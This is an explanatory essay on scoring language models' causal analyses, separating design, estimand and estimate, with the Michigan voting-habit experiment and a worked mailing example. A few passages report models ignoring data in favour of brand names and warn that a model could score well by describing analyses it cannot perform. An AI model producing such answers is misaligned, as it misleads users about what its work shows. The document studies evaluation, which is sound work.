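# Scoring the design, the causal quantity and the estimate separately when language models analyse data

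## What are the parts of a causal analysis?

A causal analysis uses data to estimate how much one thing changes another, such as how far a drug lowers blood pressure or how much an extra year of school adds to wages. A simple comparison is usually misleading, so economists, epidemiologists and political scientists have developed other methods. Given a question and a data file, a language model can now choose a method, write and run the code, and report an effect. The reported effect depends on several earlier choices, any of which can be wrong while the others are right.

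For example, people who vote in one election are much more likely to vote in the next, partly because some people care about politics and others don't. But voting may also be a habit, where voting once makes a person more likely to vote again. *Is Voting Habit Forming?* (Coppock and Green, 2016) looks for this habit in an experiment from Michigan. Before the municipal elections of November 2007, researchers mailed letters to randomly chosen households urging them to vote. Some of the letters also listed the recipients' past turnout. A control group of about 760,000 people got no letter. Michigan held a presidential primary two months later, and public records show who voted in each election.

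| Part | What it is | In the voting study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What somebody wants to know, in ordinary words | Does voting once make people likelier to vote again? |
| Causal quantity (estimand) | The exact effect: which treatment, on which outcome, for whom | Effect of voting in November 2007 on voting in January 2008, among people whom the letter brought to the polls |
| Design (identification strategy) | The source of comparison, with its assumptions | The random mailing, as an "instrument" |
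| Controls | The variables the analysis adjusts for | None needed, if chance alone decided who got a letter |
| Estimator | The procedure that turns data into a number | Two-stage least squares, a regression method for instruments |
| Estimate | The number | 33.6 percentage points |
| Standard error | How far the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample | 6.7 points |

The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from roughly 20 to 47 points. Calculating the standard error also involves a choice. The researchers assigned letters to households, so Coppock and Green allowed for housemates behaving alike instead of treating voters as independent.

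### Whose effect?

Let D be 1 if a person votes in November and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the person votes in January and 0 if not. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the value Y would take if they voted in November, and Y(0), the value it would take if they did not. The effect of voting in November for that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so analysts use averages, written E[...], and must specify which people they are averaging over.

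- ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the average treatment effect: everyone in the study population.
- ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1], the average effect on the treated: only the people who did vote in November.
- LATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D(1) = 1, D(0) = 0], the local average treatment effect. D(1) and D(0) stand for whether a person would vote in November with and without the letter, so this is the average for "compliers", who vote if the letter comes and otherwise don't.
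- CATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], the conditional average treatment effect: people who share some characteristic x, such as being 25 years old.

An analyst can't pick out the compliers in a voter file the way they can pick out the 25-year-olds, because being a complier depends on what a person would have done in a situation that never arose. Their share is still easy to work out. The letter that listed 2005 turnout raised November voting by 5.0 percentage points, from 28.2% in the control group. If it put nobody off voting, about one recipient in twenty was a complier. An estimate based on that letter applies only to that group and doesn't show what would happen to people who always vote or never do.

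### Five designs

The difference in January turnout between people who voted in November and people who did not would reflect both habit and interest in politics. A design is a way of finding a fairer comparison, and each design requires an assumption. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026), a test of language models built from published studies and textbooks, covers five designs.

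In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. The groups then differ only by luck, and the effect is a difference in means:

ATE = E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0]

The key assumption is that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, which a properly run lottery ensures. The Michigan experiment assigned the letter by lottery, so its effect on November turnout can be estimated by subtracting the turnout rate of the people who weren't sent the letter from the rate of those who were. The experiment is not a randomized trial of the effect of voting, because no researcher can assign voting by lottery.

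Conditional exogeneity, or selection on observables, is what analysts fall back on when there was no lottery at all. They assume that among people with the same recorded characteristics X, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes, in symbols (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ D | X. They then compare like with like and average over the groups:

ATE = Σₓ P(X = x) × ( E[Y | D = 1, X = x] − E[Y | D = 0, X = x] )

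Every group must contain both treated and untreated people. Here that would mean comparing November's voters and non-voters of the same age, sex and past turnout, and assuming that nothing else separates them. That is a strong assumption, because a voter file doesn't record enthusiasm.

An instrumental variable, Z, pushes some people into treatment and has no other route to the outcome. The random letter is meant to be one. Its effect on January turnout, divided by its effect on November turnout, gives the effect for compliers:

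LATE = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z) = ( E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] ) / ( E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0] )

The second form applies when Z takes only two values. For the letter listing 2005 turnout, Coppock and Green report an effect of 37.3 points, which implies that the letter raised January turnout by about 1.9 points. That whole rise has to come from the one recipient in twenty who voted in November because of the letter, so the effect for them is large. The method requires that the letter change November turnout (relevance), be independent of potential outcomes (independence), keep nobody at home who would otherwise have voted (monotonicity), and affect January turnout only through November turnout (exclusion).

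Exclusion is the least secure of the assumptions. In January, people might still have been thinking about a letter telling them that their turnout is on public record. Coppock and Green could partly check this because a random subset of recipients got a second letter just before the general election of November 2008. The second letter changed turnout by 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. If people were voting because they remembered being watched, a reminder should have had a larger effect. This is decent evidence for exclusion, though it comes from an election a year after the first letter, whereas the January election was only two months after it.

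Regression discontinuity uses a rule with a threshold. Treatment switches on when some "running variable" R passes a cutoff c, and the effect is the jump in outcomes there:

τ = lim(r↓c) E[Y | R = r] − lim(r↑c) E[Y | R = r]

The analyst assumes that without the treatment, average outcomes would have run smoothly through the cutoff, so people just either side of it are comparable. Where crossing the cutoff only raises the chance of treatment (a "fuzzy" design), the analyst divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in treatment, as in an instrumental variables analysis. Coppock and Green applied this to birth dates, comparing people who turned 18 just before an election with people born days too late to vote in it. They found that voting in the 2008 presidential election raised turnout in the 2010 midterms by 9 percentage points.

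That is about a quarter of the Michigan figure, but both could be right because they measure different effects. One concerns 18-year-olds and a gap of two years, the other registered voters of all ages, a low-key local election and a gap of two months. An earlier mobilisation experiment, from 1998, gave 46.7 points, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. In their own plain-language account, *Measuring the Habit-forming Effects of Voting*, Coppock and Green (2015) put the average at about 10 points and stress how much it varies by place, time and voter. "The effect of voting on later voting" is therefore not a causal quantity until the population and the pair of elections are specified, and no estimate of it can be judged right or wrong before then.

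Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. The analyst takes the change in a treated group and subtracts the change in an untreated one:

ATT = ( E[Y after | D = 1] − E[Y before | D = 1] ) − ( E[Y after | D = 0] − E[Y before | D = 0] )

Suppose there had been no letters. In November 2007, 224 Michigan cities held elections. An analyst could compare the change in primary turnout from one presidential cycle to the next in those cities with the change in cities that held none. The treatment would now be a local election, not an individual's vote. The key assumption, parallel trends, is that turnout in both groups of cities would have changed by the same amount without the November elections, even if it started at different levels. This assumption would probably fail if the cities with elections also had faster-ageing populations.

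### Controls that help and controls that harm

Adding controls can make several of these designs valid. For instance, parallel trends may hold only among cities of similar income, in which case the analysis should control for income. But more controls are not always safer. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains why, using diagrams in which arrows stand for causes.

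A confounder causes both the treatment and the outcome. For example, interest in politics makes people more likely to vote in both November and January, so an analysis that leaves it out overestimates how much voting in November leads people to vote again in January. Adjusting for interest in politics removes that bias.

A mediator sits on the causal path between the treatment and the outcome. If campaigns phone whoever voted most recently, and the calls raise turnout, then part of the effect of voting in November runs through the calls. An analyst who compares only people who received the same number of calls leaves out that part of the effect.

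Colliders are harder to see. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and it causes no bias unless the analysis adjusts for it, which creates an association between its causes where none existed. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of birth weight. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, yet among babies of low birth weight the pattern reverses. A non-smoker's underweight baby must be underweight for some other reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be deadlier than smoking. The reversal therefore probably doesn't mean that smoking protects small babies.

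Cinelli and colleagues show that a variable's timing does not settle whether to control for it. Textbooks often advise controlling for variables fixed before the treatment and leaving out those that came after, but some post-treatment variables are harmless to include, and controlling for some pre-treatment variables causes bias. For example, when the question is whether one person's civic engagement spreads to another, controlling for an existing friendship between them can bias the answer, because the friendship may itself be a product of both their characters. In one of the paper's diagrams, a single variable is both a confounder and a collider, so the answer is biased whether or not the analyst controls for it.

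The Michigan letter is one such trap, because it is a valid instrument but a bad control. Adding it to an ordinary regression of January voting on November voting does not adjust for interest in politics, and in a linear model it makes the bias from that source worse. The letter looks like a natural control because it came before the November vote and predicts it.

### Why identification comes before estimation

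Identification means showing that, under stated assumptions, one could determine the causal quantity from the kind of data at hand. Estimation means computing that quantity, with its uncertainty, from the finite dataset available. Economists encountered the difference when they tried to draw supply and demand curves from records of prices and quantities. They understood the problem by the 1920s, and in 1928 Philip Wright proposed instrumental variables in an appendix that *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) describes as far ahead of its time.

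The term "identifiability" and the clearest early statement of the problem come from Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*. Each recorded price and quantity is a point where a supply line and a demand line cross, and unseen shocks keep shifting both lines. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation, and presents the result as the demand equation. This false equation has the right form and fits every observation perfectly, so no amount of data can show that its slope is wrong.

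Now suppose that rainfall affects supply but not demand. Any mixture of the two equations then contains rainfall, so it can't be mistaken for the demand equation. This allows the demand curve to be identified, provided that rainfall does affect supply, which is the relevance condition. The supply curve still can't be identified. Rainfall has the same role here as the letter in Michigan.

Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, define the idea generally. Let S be any state of the world that the assumptions allow, λ(S) what an observer would know in that state, and θ(S) the quantity of interest. Then θ is identifiable at an observation ℓ₀ if every S with λ(S) = ℓ₀ has the same θ(S). The prankster's market and the true one have the same λ but different θ, so θ is not identifiable there. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms that econometricians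 have coined for varieties of identification, but this core sense is enough for what follows.

The Michigan data show both kinds of problem. The plainest letter, which only appealed to civic duty, raised November turnout by just 1.4 points, and the resulting estimate of the habit effect is 18.0 points with a standard error of 46.6. That estimate is close to useless, but this is a problem of estimation, and sending many more letters would fix it. Comparing voters with non-voters among the 760,000 people who got no letter would give a tiny standard error, but the estimate would mix the effect of habit with that of interest in politics. Ten times as many records would make it more precise without removing that bias.

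So the causal quantity and the design have to be settled on grounds other than the output. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to state a "theoretical estimand" without referring to a statistical model. Researchers then use identification assumptions to link it to an "empirical estimand", and only after that turn to the data. In the voting study, the theoretical estimand would be the habit effect among compliers, and the empirical estimand would be the ratio of two differences in turnout.

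Drug regulators reached a similar position. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline agreed between regulators and industry, separates the estimand (a precise description of the effect), the estimator (the method of analysis) and the estimate (the number). One of its examples is a trial in which some patients take extra medication. Researchers could ask what effect the drug has whatever else patients take, or what effect it would have had if no extra medication had been available. Measurements made after a patient takes extra medication are directly relevant to the first question but not the second, so researchers have to choose the question before they can choose the analysis. ICH warns against letting the method of analysis determine the estimand.

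Practice is less orderly than this. In Michigan the available design narrowed the quantity, because the habit theory is about voters in general but the letter can only be used to estimate the effect for compliers. ICH also expects some iteration until the estimand is both relevant and possible to estimate reliably. It is reasonable to revise the target openly because no design can reach it, but not to run whichever regression is convenient and name the quantity afterwards.

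### What a language model has to supply

Sawarni and colleagues turned the Michigan study into a test item. The model receives the voter records, a description of the columns, and a question about the effect of voting in November 2007 on voting in January 2008 for people whose turnout the experimental encouragement changed. The question doesn't mention an instrument or a LATE, so the model has to infer the quantity from the description of those people and identify the mailing column as the instrument, not the treatment. It must also name the treatment, the outcome and any controls, then write code that returns an estimate and a standard error. For a regression discontinuity, it would have to give the running variable and the cutoff, and for difference-in-differences, the time and group columns.

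An evaluator can check each of these separately: whether a column name matches the reference, whether the controls omit a confounder or include a mediator, and whether the code runs and gives an estimate close to the reference. Assumptions are harder to check. The voter file doesn't record whether people still had the letter in mind that January, so an evaluator can check whether a model states the exclusion restriction and defends it sensibly, but not whether the restriction is true.

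## What does a score on the final estimate measure, and what does it hide?

The simplest way to grade a model's causal analysis is to check only whether its final estimate is close enough to a reference answer. QRData, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, works this way. It has 411 questions about spreadsheet-style data, some of them causal. Sawarni and colleagues note that it doesn't evaluate identification separately from estimation.

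Even with this kind of grading, it can be hard to find the answer in the system's output. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, ran a data-analysis system called LAMBDA on 153 QRData questions with numerical answers and then checked every transcript by hand. LAMBDA answered 72 correctly. A crude grader, which took the last number in the output and allowed an error of 2%, found only 19 of those 72. LAMBDA tends to end with numbered suggestions for next steps, so the last number may be unrelated to the question. A better parser, which searched for the passage most relevant to the question, found 62, and a language model reading the whole output found 70. None of the graders marked a wrong answer as correct. The same analyses would therefore have scored 12% with the crude grader and 46% with the language model.

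### Measures of closeness

Suppose the evaluator has extracted the number correctly. Write τ̂ and SE for the model's estimate and standard error, and τ* and SE* for the reference values. Sawarni and colleagues calculate several measures of how well they agree:

- Relative error: |τ̂ − τ*| / |τ*|.
- Estimate inside the reference interval: whether τ̂ lies between τ* − 1.96 SE* and τ* + 1.96 SE*.
- Interval overlap: whether the two 95% intervals have any values in common. The Jaccard index gives the degree of overlap, as the length the intervals share divided by the total length they cover. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they don't touch.
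- Agreement on significance: whether both intervals exclude zero or both include it.
- Opposite-direction flag: a warning that both intervals exclude zero but lie on opposite sides of it.

They also record the gap between the two standard errors.

Relative error is the most intuitive of these, but it is misleading for small effects. If the reference is 0.002 and the model reports 0.004, the error is 100%, even though hardly anyone would care about the difference. If the reference is zero, relative error is undefined. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark built on artificial datasets, avoids both problems by dividing the error by one plus a scale that depends on the type of task. The denominator can't fall below 1, so tiny effects no longer produce enormous scores. However, errors on small effects, such as a few percentage points of turnout, then all look minor.

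The interval measures depend on how precise the reference is. For the Michigan letter that appealed only to civic duty, the reference interval runs from −73 to 109 percentage points. Turnout effects can't exceed 100 points in either direction, so every possible answer above −73 falls inside. The yes-or-no overlap test is even easier to pass, because a model can do so by reporting a very large standard error.

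The Jaccard index solves that problem, but it can penalise precision. When the model's interval lies entirely inside the reference interval, the index equals the model's standard error divided by the reference standard error. A model that gets exactly the right estimate by a more precise method would therefore lose marks.

Agreement on significance is sensitive to small differences near the threshold. For example, estimates 1.9 and 2.0 standard errors from zero count as disagreeing. The opposite-direction flag detects only the worst errors, and it cannot be triggered when the reference is not significant.

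The same answers can look quite different depending on the measure. Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 on 174 questions. The model's interval overlapped the reference interval 89% of the time, its estimate fell inside the reference interval 83% of the time, and its result matched the reference on significance 79% of the time. The median relative error was 13.5% and the median Jaccard index was 0.63. Only two answers were statistically significant in the wrong direction.

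A mismatch in units can distort several of these measures. If the reference is 0.05 and the model reports 5 because it uses percentage points, the relative error is 9,900%, even though the analysis is correct. Sawarni and colleagues' evaluator therefore has an optional setting that multiplies the model's estimate and standard error by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 if that brings the estimate closer to the reference.

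Automatic rescaling doesn't distinguish unit mistakes from other large mistakes. Dividing an overestimate τ̂ by ten brings it closer to the reference τ* when τ̂ − τ* is larger than τ* − τ̂/10, or when τ̂ is more than about 1.8 times τ*. Many ordinary errors are that large. In an early trial of CausalVerify, a benchmark that runs model-written code and checks the result, models from two companies answered a regression discontinuity question with 5.075, when the reference was 1.428 (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026, *CAUSALVERIFY*). The models had run a standard estimator on a truncated range of the data, which has nothing to do with units. CausalVerify doesn't rescale answers, but dividing this one by ten would give 0.51 and reduce its relative error from 255% to 64%.

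A more cautious approach is to flag suspicious units and leave the number unchanged. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) does this in a test based on hospital data with known effects planted in it. The paper reports effects as proportions, and its procedure flags any estimate that matches a dollar amount in the model's response so that dollars aren't compared with proportions.

### How close is close enough?

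Evaluators have chosen very different tolerances. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues), a benchmark of over 300 questions from publications, textbooks and simulations, requires an estimate within 5% of the reference. *SleuthBench* (2026), a test of statistical work on tables, also uses 5%. Zhang and colleagues allow an error of 50% in their code test, where models write programs to analyse 100 artificial datasets. In their second, paired test, a model commits to a design for a real paper and then analyses a synthetic twin, an artificial dataset built to share that paper's design. The model's estimate must be within half the reference standard error of the reference estimate, and its standard error must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference one.

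For example, Acharya and colleagues adapted a question from David Card's 1993 study of schooling and wages, which used living near a college as an instrument for education. The reference answer is 0.132, or roughly 13% higher wages for each extra year of school, with a standard error of 0.049.

| Rule | Estimates that would pass |
|---|---|
| Within 5% | 0.125 to 0.139 |
| Within half a standard error | 0.108 to 0.157 |
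| Within 50% | 0.066 to 0.198 |
| Inside the reference interval | 0.036 to 0.228 |

The 5% rule allows a deviation of only about a seventh of a standard error here, but sampling variation is no reason to allow more. Standard errors describe variation between samples, and the model has the same sample as the reference analysis. Two people who run the same regression on the same file should get the same number to several decimal places. When Zhang and colleagues reran the model-written programs from their code test, 425 of the 426 working programs gave the same coefficient as before. Accepting any estimate "inside the reference interval" is therefore much more lenient than it sounds.

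A tolerance has to allow for reasonable variation in method. Sawarni and colleagues point out that two analysts may choose different bandwidths (how far from the cutoff to look) for a regression discontinuity and get different estimates without either having made a mistake. A 5% rule will fail some of those analysts, and there is no obvious percentage that would pass all of them and nobody else.

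The comparison also changes if the reference is the true effect planted in an artificial dataset, because sampling noise then matters a great deal. In 58 of Zhang and colleagues' 100 datasets, the planted effect differed by at least 10% from the estimate that the benchmark's own method gave on the same data. That method would therefore fail a 5% rule applied to planted effects more than half the time. This is why Zhang and colleagues compare models with the benchmark's estimate instead. The resulting score measures only whether a model reproduced a particular calculation, not whether it recovered the true effect.

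Unlike a percentage tolerance, a tolerance of half a standard error still works when the effect is close to zero. This matters for the paired test because some of its planted effects are deliberately smaller than one standard error. The tolerance also becomes stricter as datasets grow. With Card's data it allows an error of about 19%, and with a hundred times as many people it would allow about 2%.

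When Zhang and colleagues tried several tolerances from 10% to 100% on seven models, the ranking of the models stayed the same, but the number of failures changed considerably. Among the 426 programs that ran, 116 failed at a tolerance of 10%, 66 at 50% and 60 at 100%. Of these programs, 26 gave no usable coefficient and would fail at any tolerance. Of the other 90 programs that failed at 10%, more than half passed at 50%, leaving 40 wrong estimates. A tolerance of 100% is a weak test of accuracy, because an estimate of exactly zero would always pass.

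### Three analyses of one mailing

A made-up example shows how these rules treat different kinds of mistake. Suppose researchers send a letter to a randomly chosen tenth of several thousand voters. The letter raises turnout in the next election by 0.60, far more than any of the Michigan letters did, and turnout in the election after that by 0.06. The researchers want to know how much voting in the first election affects voting in the second among people who voted in the first because of the letter. The answer is a LATE of 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10, with a standard error of 0.04 and a 95% interval from 0.022 to 0.178.

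Three models analyse the data.

Analysis A correctly uses the random mailing as its design, but it estimates the wrong causal quantity. It reports the effect of the letter on later voting without dividing by 0.60, which gives 0.06 with a standard error of 0.024.

Analysis B doesn't use the letter and compares people who voted in the first election with people who didn't. Its estimate is 0.11, with a standard error of 0.015. The design is wrong because interest in politics is a confounder.

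Analysis C has the right design and targets the right causal quantity. But the file uses the number 9 to mark a missing record of the later vote, and C's code treats the nines as data. By chance, missing records are about one percentage point more common among people who got the letter. This raises the letter's apparent effect on later voting by about 0.09, to 0.15. C's estimate is therefore 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, with a standard error of 0.08.

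| Rule | A: wrong quantity | B: wrong design | C: coding mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (standard error) | 0.06 (0.024) | 0.11 (0.015) | 0.25 (0.08) |
| 95% interval | 0.013 to 0.107 | 0.081 to 0.139 | 0.093 to 0.407 |
| Relative error | 40% | 10% | 150% |
| Within 5% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Within 50% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Inside the reference interval | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Intervals overlap | Pass | Pass | Pass |
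| Jaccard index | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Agreement on significance | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Opposite-direction flag | No | No | No |
| Within half a standard error | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Standard-error ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 | Fail (0.60) | Fail (0.38) | Fail (2.00) |
| Estimate after automatic rescaling | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.025 |

C is the only analysis with nothing wrong in its plan, but it does worst on almost every line. An evaluator using the 50% rule or the reference interval would conclude that A and B were right and C was wrong. The 5% rule correctly fails all three, but it doesn't let an evaluator distinguish a conceptual mistake from a forgotten line of data cleaning.

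B's estimate is the closest to the reference estimate, but its Jaccard index is lower than A's. B's interval lies entirely inside the reference interval, so the index is the ratio of their widths, 0.015 / 0.04, or 0.38. With the same standard error, an estimate that matched the reference value of 0.10 exactly would have scored no higher.

Of the paired test's two rules, B fails only the one on the standard-error ratio. Comparing voters with non-voters usually gives a more precise estimate than using an instrument, so B's standard error is suspiciously small. This is an indirect way to detect a wrong design. If B had discarded six-sevenths of its data at random, its standard error would have risen to about 0.04, and with an estimate still near 0.11 it would have passed both rules.

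Automatic rescaling makes things worse. C's estimate of 0.25 is more than 1.8 times the reference, so the evaluator would divide it by ten. The result, 0.025, falls just inside the reference interval, so C would now pass because the evaluator corrected a units error that didn't exist. Its Jaccard index would fall from 0.22 to 0.11.

Mistakes can also cancel out. A model that reported the letter's own effect, like A, and also left the nines in, like C, would get 0.15, which is inside the reference interval without any rescaling. It would pass the rule that C fails, even though it makes one more mistake than C.

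Whether A passes depends heavily on how effective the letter is. The letter's own effect, which econometricians call the reduced form, equals the LATE multiplied by the letter's effect on turnout in the first election. If a model reports the reduced form instead of the LATE, its relative error is one minus the effect on first-election turnout, or 40% here. The Michigan letter that listed 2005 turnout had a much weaker effect on voting, so the same mistake would produce an obvious error of 95%. With a 50% tolerance, the mistake passes whenever the encouragement changes the behaviour of at least half the people who get it.

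This is a realistic worry, because Zhang and colleagues list the reduced form among the coefficients that models most often report in place of the correct one. Their scoring rules for instrumental variables accept only the coefficient on the treatment itself, which gives some protection beyond the tolerance. But someone who looks only at the number, without checking what it represents, doesn't have that protection.

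### How a wrong design gets close to the right number

B's estimate has two components:

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + ( E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] )

The left side is the difference in later turnout between voters and non-voters. On the right, the first term is the effect of voting on the people who voted (the ATT), and the bracket is the confounding, which is the difference in later turnout that would have existed even if the voters had not voted.

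There may not be much confounding. The effect on voters might be 0.10 and the pre-existing difference 0.01, in which case B's method happens to be fairly harmless in this town.

Another possibility is that two errors offset each other. Perhaps the pre-existing difference is 0.07 and voting has an effect of only 0.04 on the people who voted, because many of them were committed voters already. B would still report 0.11, despite getting both the effect on voters and the amount of confounding badly wrong.

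The tolerance determines how much of this confounding goes unnoticed. Suppose the effect on voters is 0.10, the same as the reference. Then B would pass the 5% rule with a pre-existing difference of up to 0.005, the half-standard-error rule with up to 0.02, and the 50% rule with up to 0.05. It would fall inside the reference interval with a difference of up to 0.078, which is 78% of the effect.

A similar thing happens when models answer in words. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models data about a drink and changed only its brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that the drink was beneficial when it was called HealthPlus and harmful when it was called UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. Their answers were right when the name matched the data, so an evaluator who used only those cases would have given both models full marks, even though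 they had ignored the data.

Benchmark builders can make lucky answers rarer if they create the data themselves. In their paired test, Zhang and colleagues run deliberately wrong analyses on each synthetic twin and require each analysis to miss the reference by at least two standard errors. A model that makes one of those mistakes is then unlikely to land within half a standard error of the reference. The mailing example would not meet this requirement, since B misses by only a quarter of a standard error. More benchmarks should probably adopt this requirement, though it only covers mistakes that the builders thought of.

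Builders who use real studies don't have this option, because they can't choose how much confounding there is. Sawarni and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 often gave a reasonable estimate alongside an incorrect specification (it got the full specification right only 38% of the time). They suggest that the model may have used a plausible approach that differed from the reference. Some of these approaches may have been valid and others may have resembled B, but the estimate alone isn't enough to tell which.

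### Is one score enough?

There is a reasonable case for scoring only the estimate, because people act on that number. A campaign manager or a health minister wants to know how large an effect is, and it is little help to them that a model named the right instrument if it then reported an effect two and a half times too large. Zhang and colleagues firmly favour separate scores, but they too argue that an evaluation has to check the target quantity itself. Otherwise, a model could do well by writing plausible descriptions of analyses it can't carry out.

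A single score also lets readers rank models without deciding whether a missing control is worse than a mislabelled causal quantity. The ranking seems fairly robust, since it didn't change when Zhang and colleagues varied the tolerance.

Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that a question and a dataset may allow several defensible designs, but their answer key contains only one. A model that used a different valid design to estimate the same effect would fail a check on its design but pass a check on its estimate, because scoring the estimate alone doesn't restrict which design the model uses.

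These arguments are weaker than they look, mostly because a benchmark has a reference answer and a real user doesn't. A user who already knew that the effect was about 0.10 wouldn't need an analysis. Users need a method that will work on the next dataset, and B's closeness to the reference in one town doesn't indicate whether its method will. In a town where voters and non-voters differ more, B's error would be larger, but its standard error would be just as small, and nothing in the output would reveal the larger error.

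People also act on the interval around an estimate. B's interval runs from 0.081 to 0.139, so a reader would rule out an effect of 0.05, but the reference interval easily includes it.

People also need to know what a number measures before they can act on it. A's 0.06 correctly measures how much the letter raises later turnout, but it doesn't answer the question about voting. A campaign deciding whether to send more letters should use 0.06, not 0.10. A tolerance wide enough to treat the two as interchangeable would hide the distinction that matters most to that campaign.

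Scoring the estimate gives credit to valid alternative analyses only if they produce nearly the same number, and analyses that use different bandwidths or different sets of valid controls often don't. A strict tolerance will therefore fail some valid analyses, and a loose one will pass analyses like B. Checking the design against a single answer key has a similar problem, but an evaluator can add a second acceptable design to the key. Adjusting the percentage tolerance can't admit a good analysis at 0.13 while excluding a bad one at 0.11.

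Research outside causal estimation gives some support to the idea that getting a good result and understanding the cause are different skills. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), language-model agents had to treat simulated organisms with a disease and diagnose what was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 for rescuing the organisms and 0.55 for diagnosis, and every other model also scored higher on rescue than on diagnosis. The rescues weren't just luck, because random treatments did no better than no treatment. The score without treatment was still above zero, since 3 of the 20 organisms started so close to the healthy range that noise could push them into it. A loose tolerance on an estimate creates the same problem. The comparison with causal estimation is limited, because someone treating a patient can see whether the patient recovers, but an analyst never sees the true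 effect.

Grading the reasoning as well as the estimate can still produce a single number. Du and colleagues grade each answer against a rubric. For questions about estimating an effect, full credit requires the model, among other things, to define the causal quantity, adjust for the right confounders, leave out irrelevant variables, choose a suitable method, give an estimate within a set tolerance and quantify the uncertainty. They average the points over all the challenges and call the result "causal reliability". The best of their ten models scored 43% when it could write code. This score is a better summary than the share of correct estimates, because a correct estimate reached by luck earns only part of the credit. But a model that always chooses good designs and gets the arithmetic wrong could get the same score as one that does the reverse.

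Leban and colleagues also calculate a composite score, but they call a single number "not the final word" and publish the components alongside it. Zhang and colleagues do not combine their scores, arguing that the total would mostly reflect the benchmark's most common kind of task.

A single score can mislead someone who is trying to improve a model. Acharya and colleagues score the choice of method and variables as well as the estimate, and the lay summary of *CauSciBench* reports that models often fall back on methods that capture correlation instead of causation. B made this mistake, and better data cleaning would not fix it. C needs one extra line of code to remove the nines, after which it would report 0.10. A developer who saw only the estimates would probably try to fix C's design first and leave B alone.

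## How are the design, the causal quantity and the controls scored?

An evaluator can tell a wrong design from a missing line of data-cleaning code only if the model writes down its design in a form that can be compared with a reference answer. In CausalReasoningBenchmark, the model fills in named fields, and a program compares each one with the reference.

Sawarni and colleagues assembled 174 questions about 139 datasets. They took 120 of the questions from 73 published papers, most of them in three political science journals, and 54 from three textbooks. They found the papers through three earlier projects, on instruments, regression discontinuity and panel data, that had each reanalysed dozens of published studies. They kept a study only if its design was clear and defensible and its documentation was good enough to reconstruct the analysis. This selection makes a single reference answer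 more reasonable than it would be for a random paper, but it probably also makes the questions tidier than ordinary research.

| Design | From papers | From textbooks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 62 | 5 | 67 |
| Regression discontinuity | 39 | 5 | 44 |
| Conditional exogeneity | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Instrumental variable | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Randomised trial | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 54 | 174 |

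All 40 conditional exogeneity questions come from textbooks, and at least 24 of them concern the same study of specialist home visits to infants. The benchmark therefore covers this design much more narrowly than the table suggests.

### The form the model fills in

The model receives the question, the data, and notes on the columns and the study. Such notes can easily reveal the answer, for instance by calling a column "the instrument", so Sawarni and colleagues had AI systems check the questions and notes for hints several times. The model can run Python on the data. It returns its code and a specification, and a program checks the specification's format before scoring it.

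Every specification has entries for the design, the causal quantity, the treatment, the outcome and the controls. Three of the designs need two more entries each. A regression discontinuity design needs the running variable and cutoff, a difference-in-differences design needs the time and group columns, and an instrumental variable design needs the instrument and a yes-or-no flag for whether the instrument is a randomised binary encouragement, such as a letter sent to people chosen at random.

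These entries are labels, column names, a flag and a number, so a model never has to defend an assumption such as the exclusion restriction. It also doesn't enter a bandwidth or say how it grouped people when calculating the standard error, so those choices affect only the score on the estimate.

### Exact matches

The design and the causal quantity must match the reference labels exactly. The treatment and the outcome must be the same sets of columns as in the reference. If a model lists turnout in both January 2008 and November 2008 as outcomes when the reference has only January, it fails the outcome check. The instrument, cutoff and other design-specific entries must also be correct.

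A program can check for exact matches in moments and gets the same result every time, and a model can't improve its score by writing persuasively. But if a file contains both a district's name and its code number, a model that picks the name will fail when the reference has the code. The labels for causal quantities cause a similar problem. Sawarni and colleagues label the effect at a cutoff CATE, because it is an average for people with a particular value of the running variable. They also describe the fuzzy version as an effect for compliers at the cutoff, which would fit the label LATE just as well. A model that chooses LATE can estimate the right jump and still fail the check on the causal quantity.

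### Required controls and bad controls

Exact matching would be far too strict for controls, because two good analysts rarely adjust for identical lists of variables. Sawarni and colleagues use two reference lists instead. Let C be the set of controls the model names, M the minimal adjustment set (the smallest set of pre-treatment variables needed for identification) and B the bad controls (post-treatment variables, mediators and colliders that would bias the estimate). The model passes if

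M ⊆ C and C ∩ B = ∅

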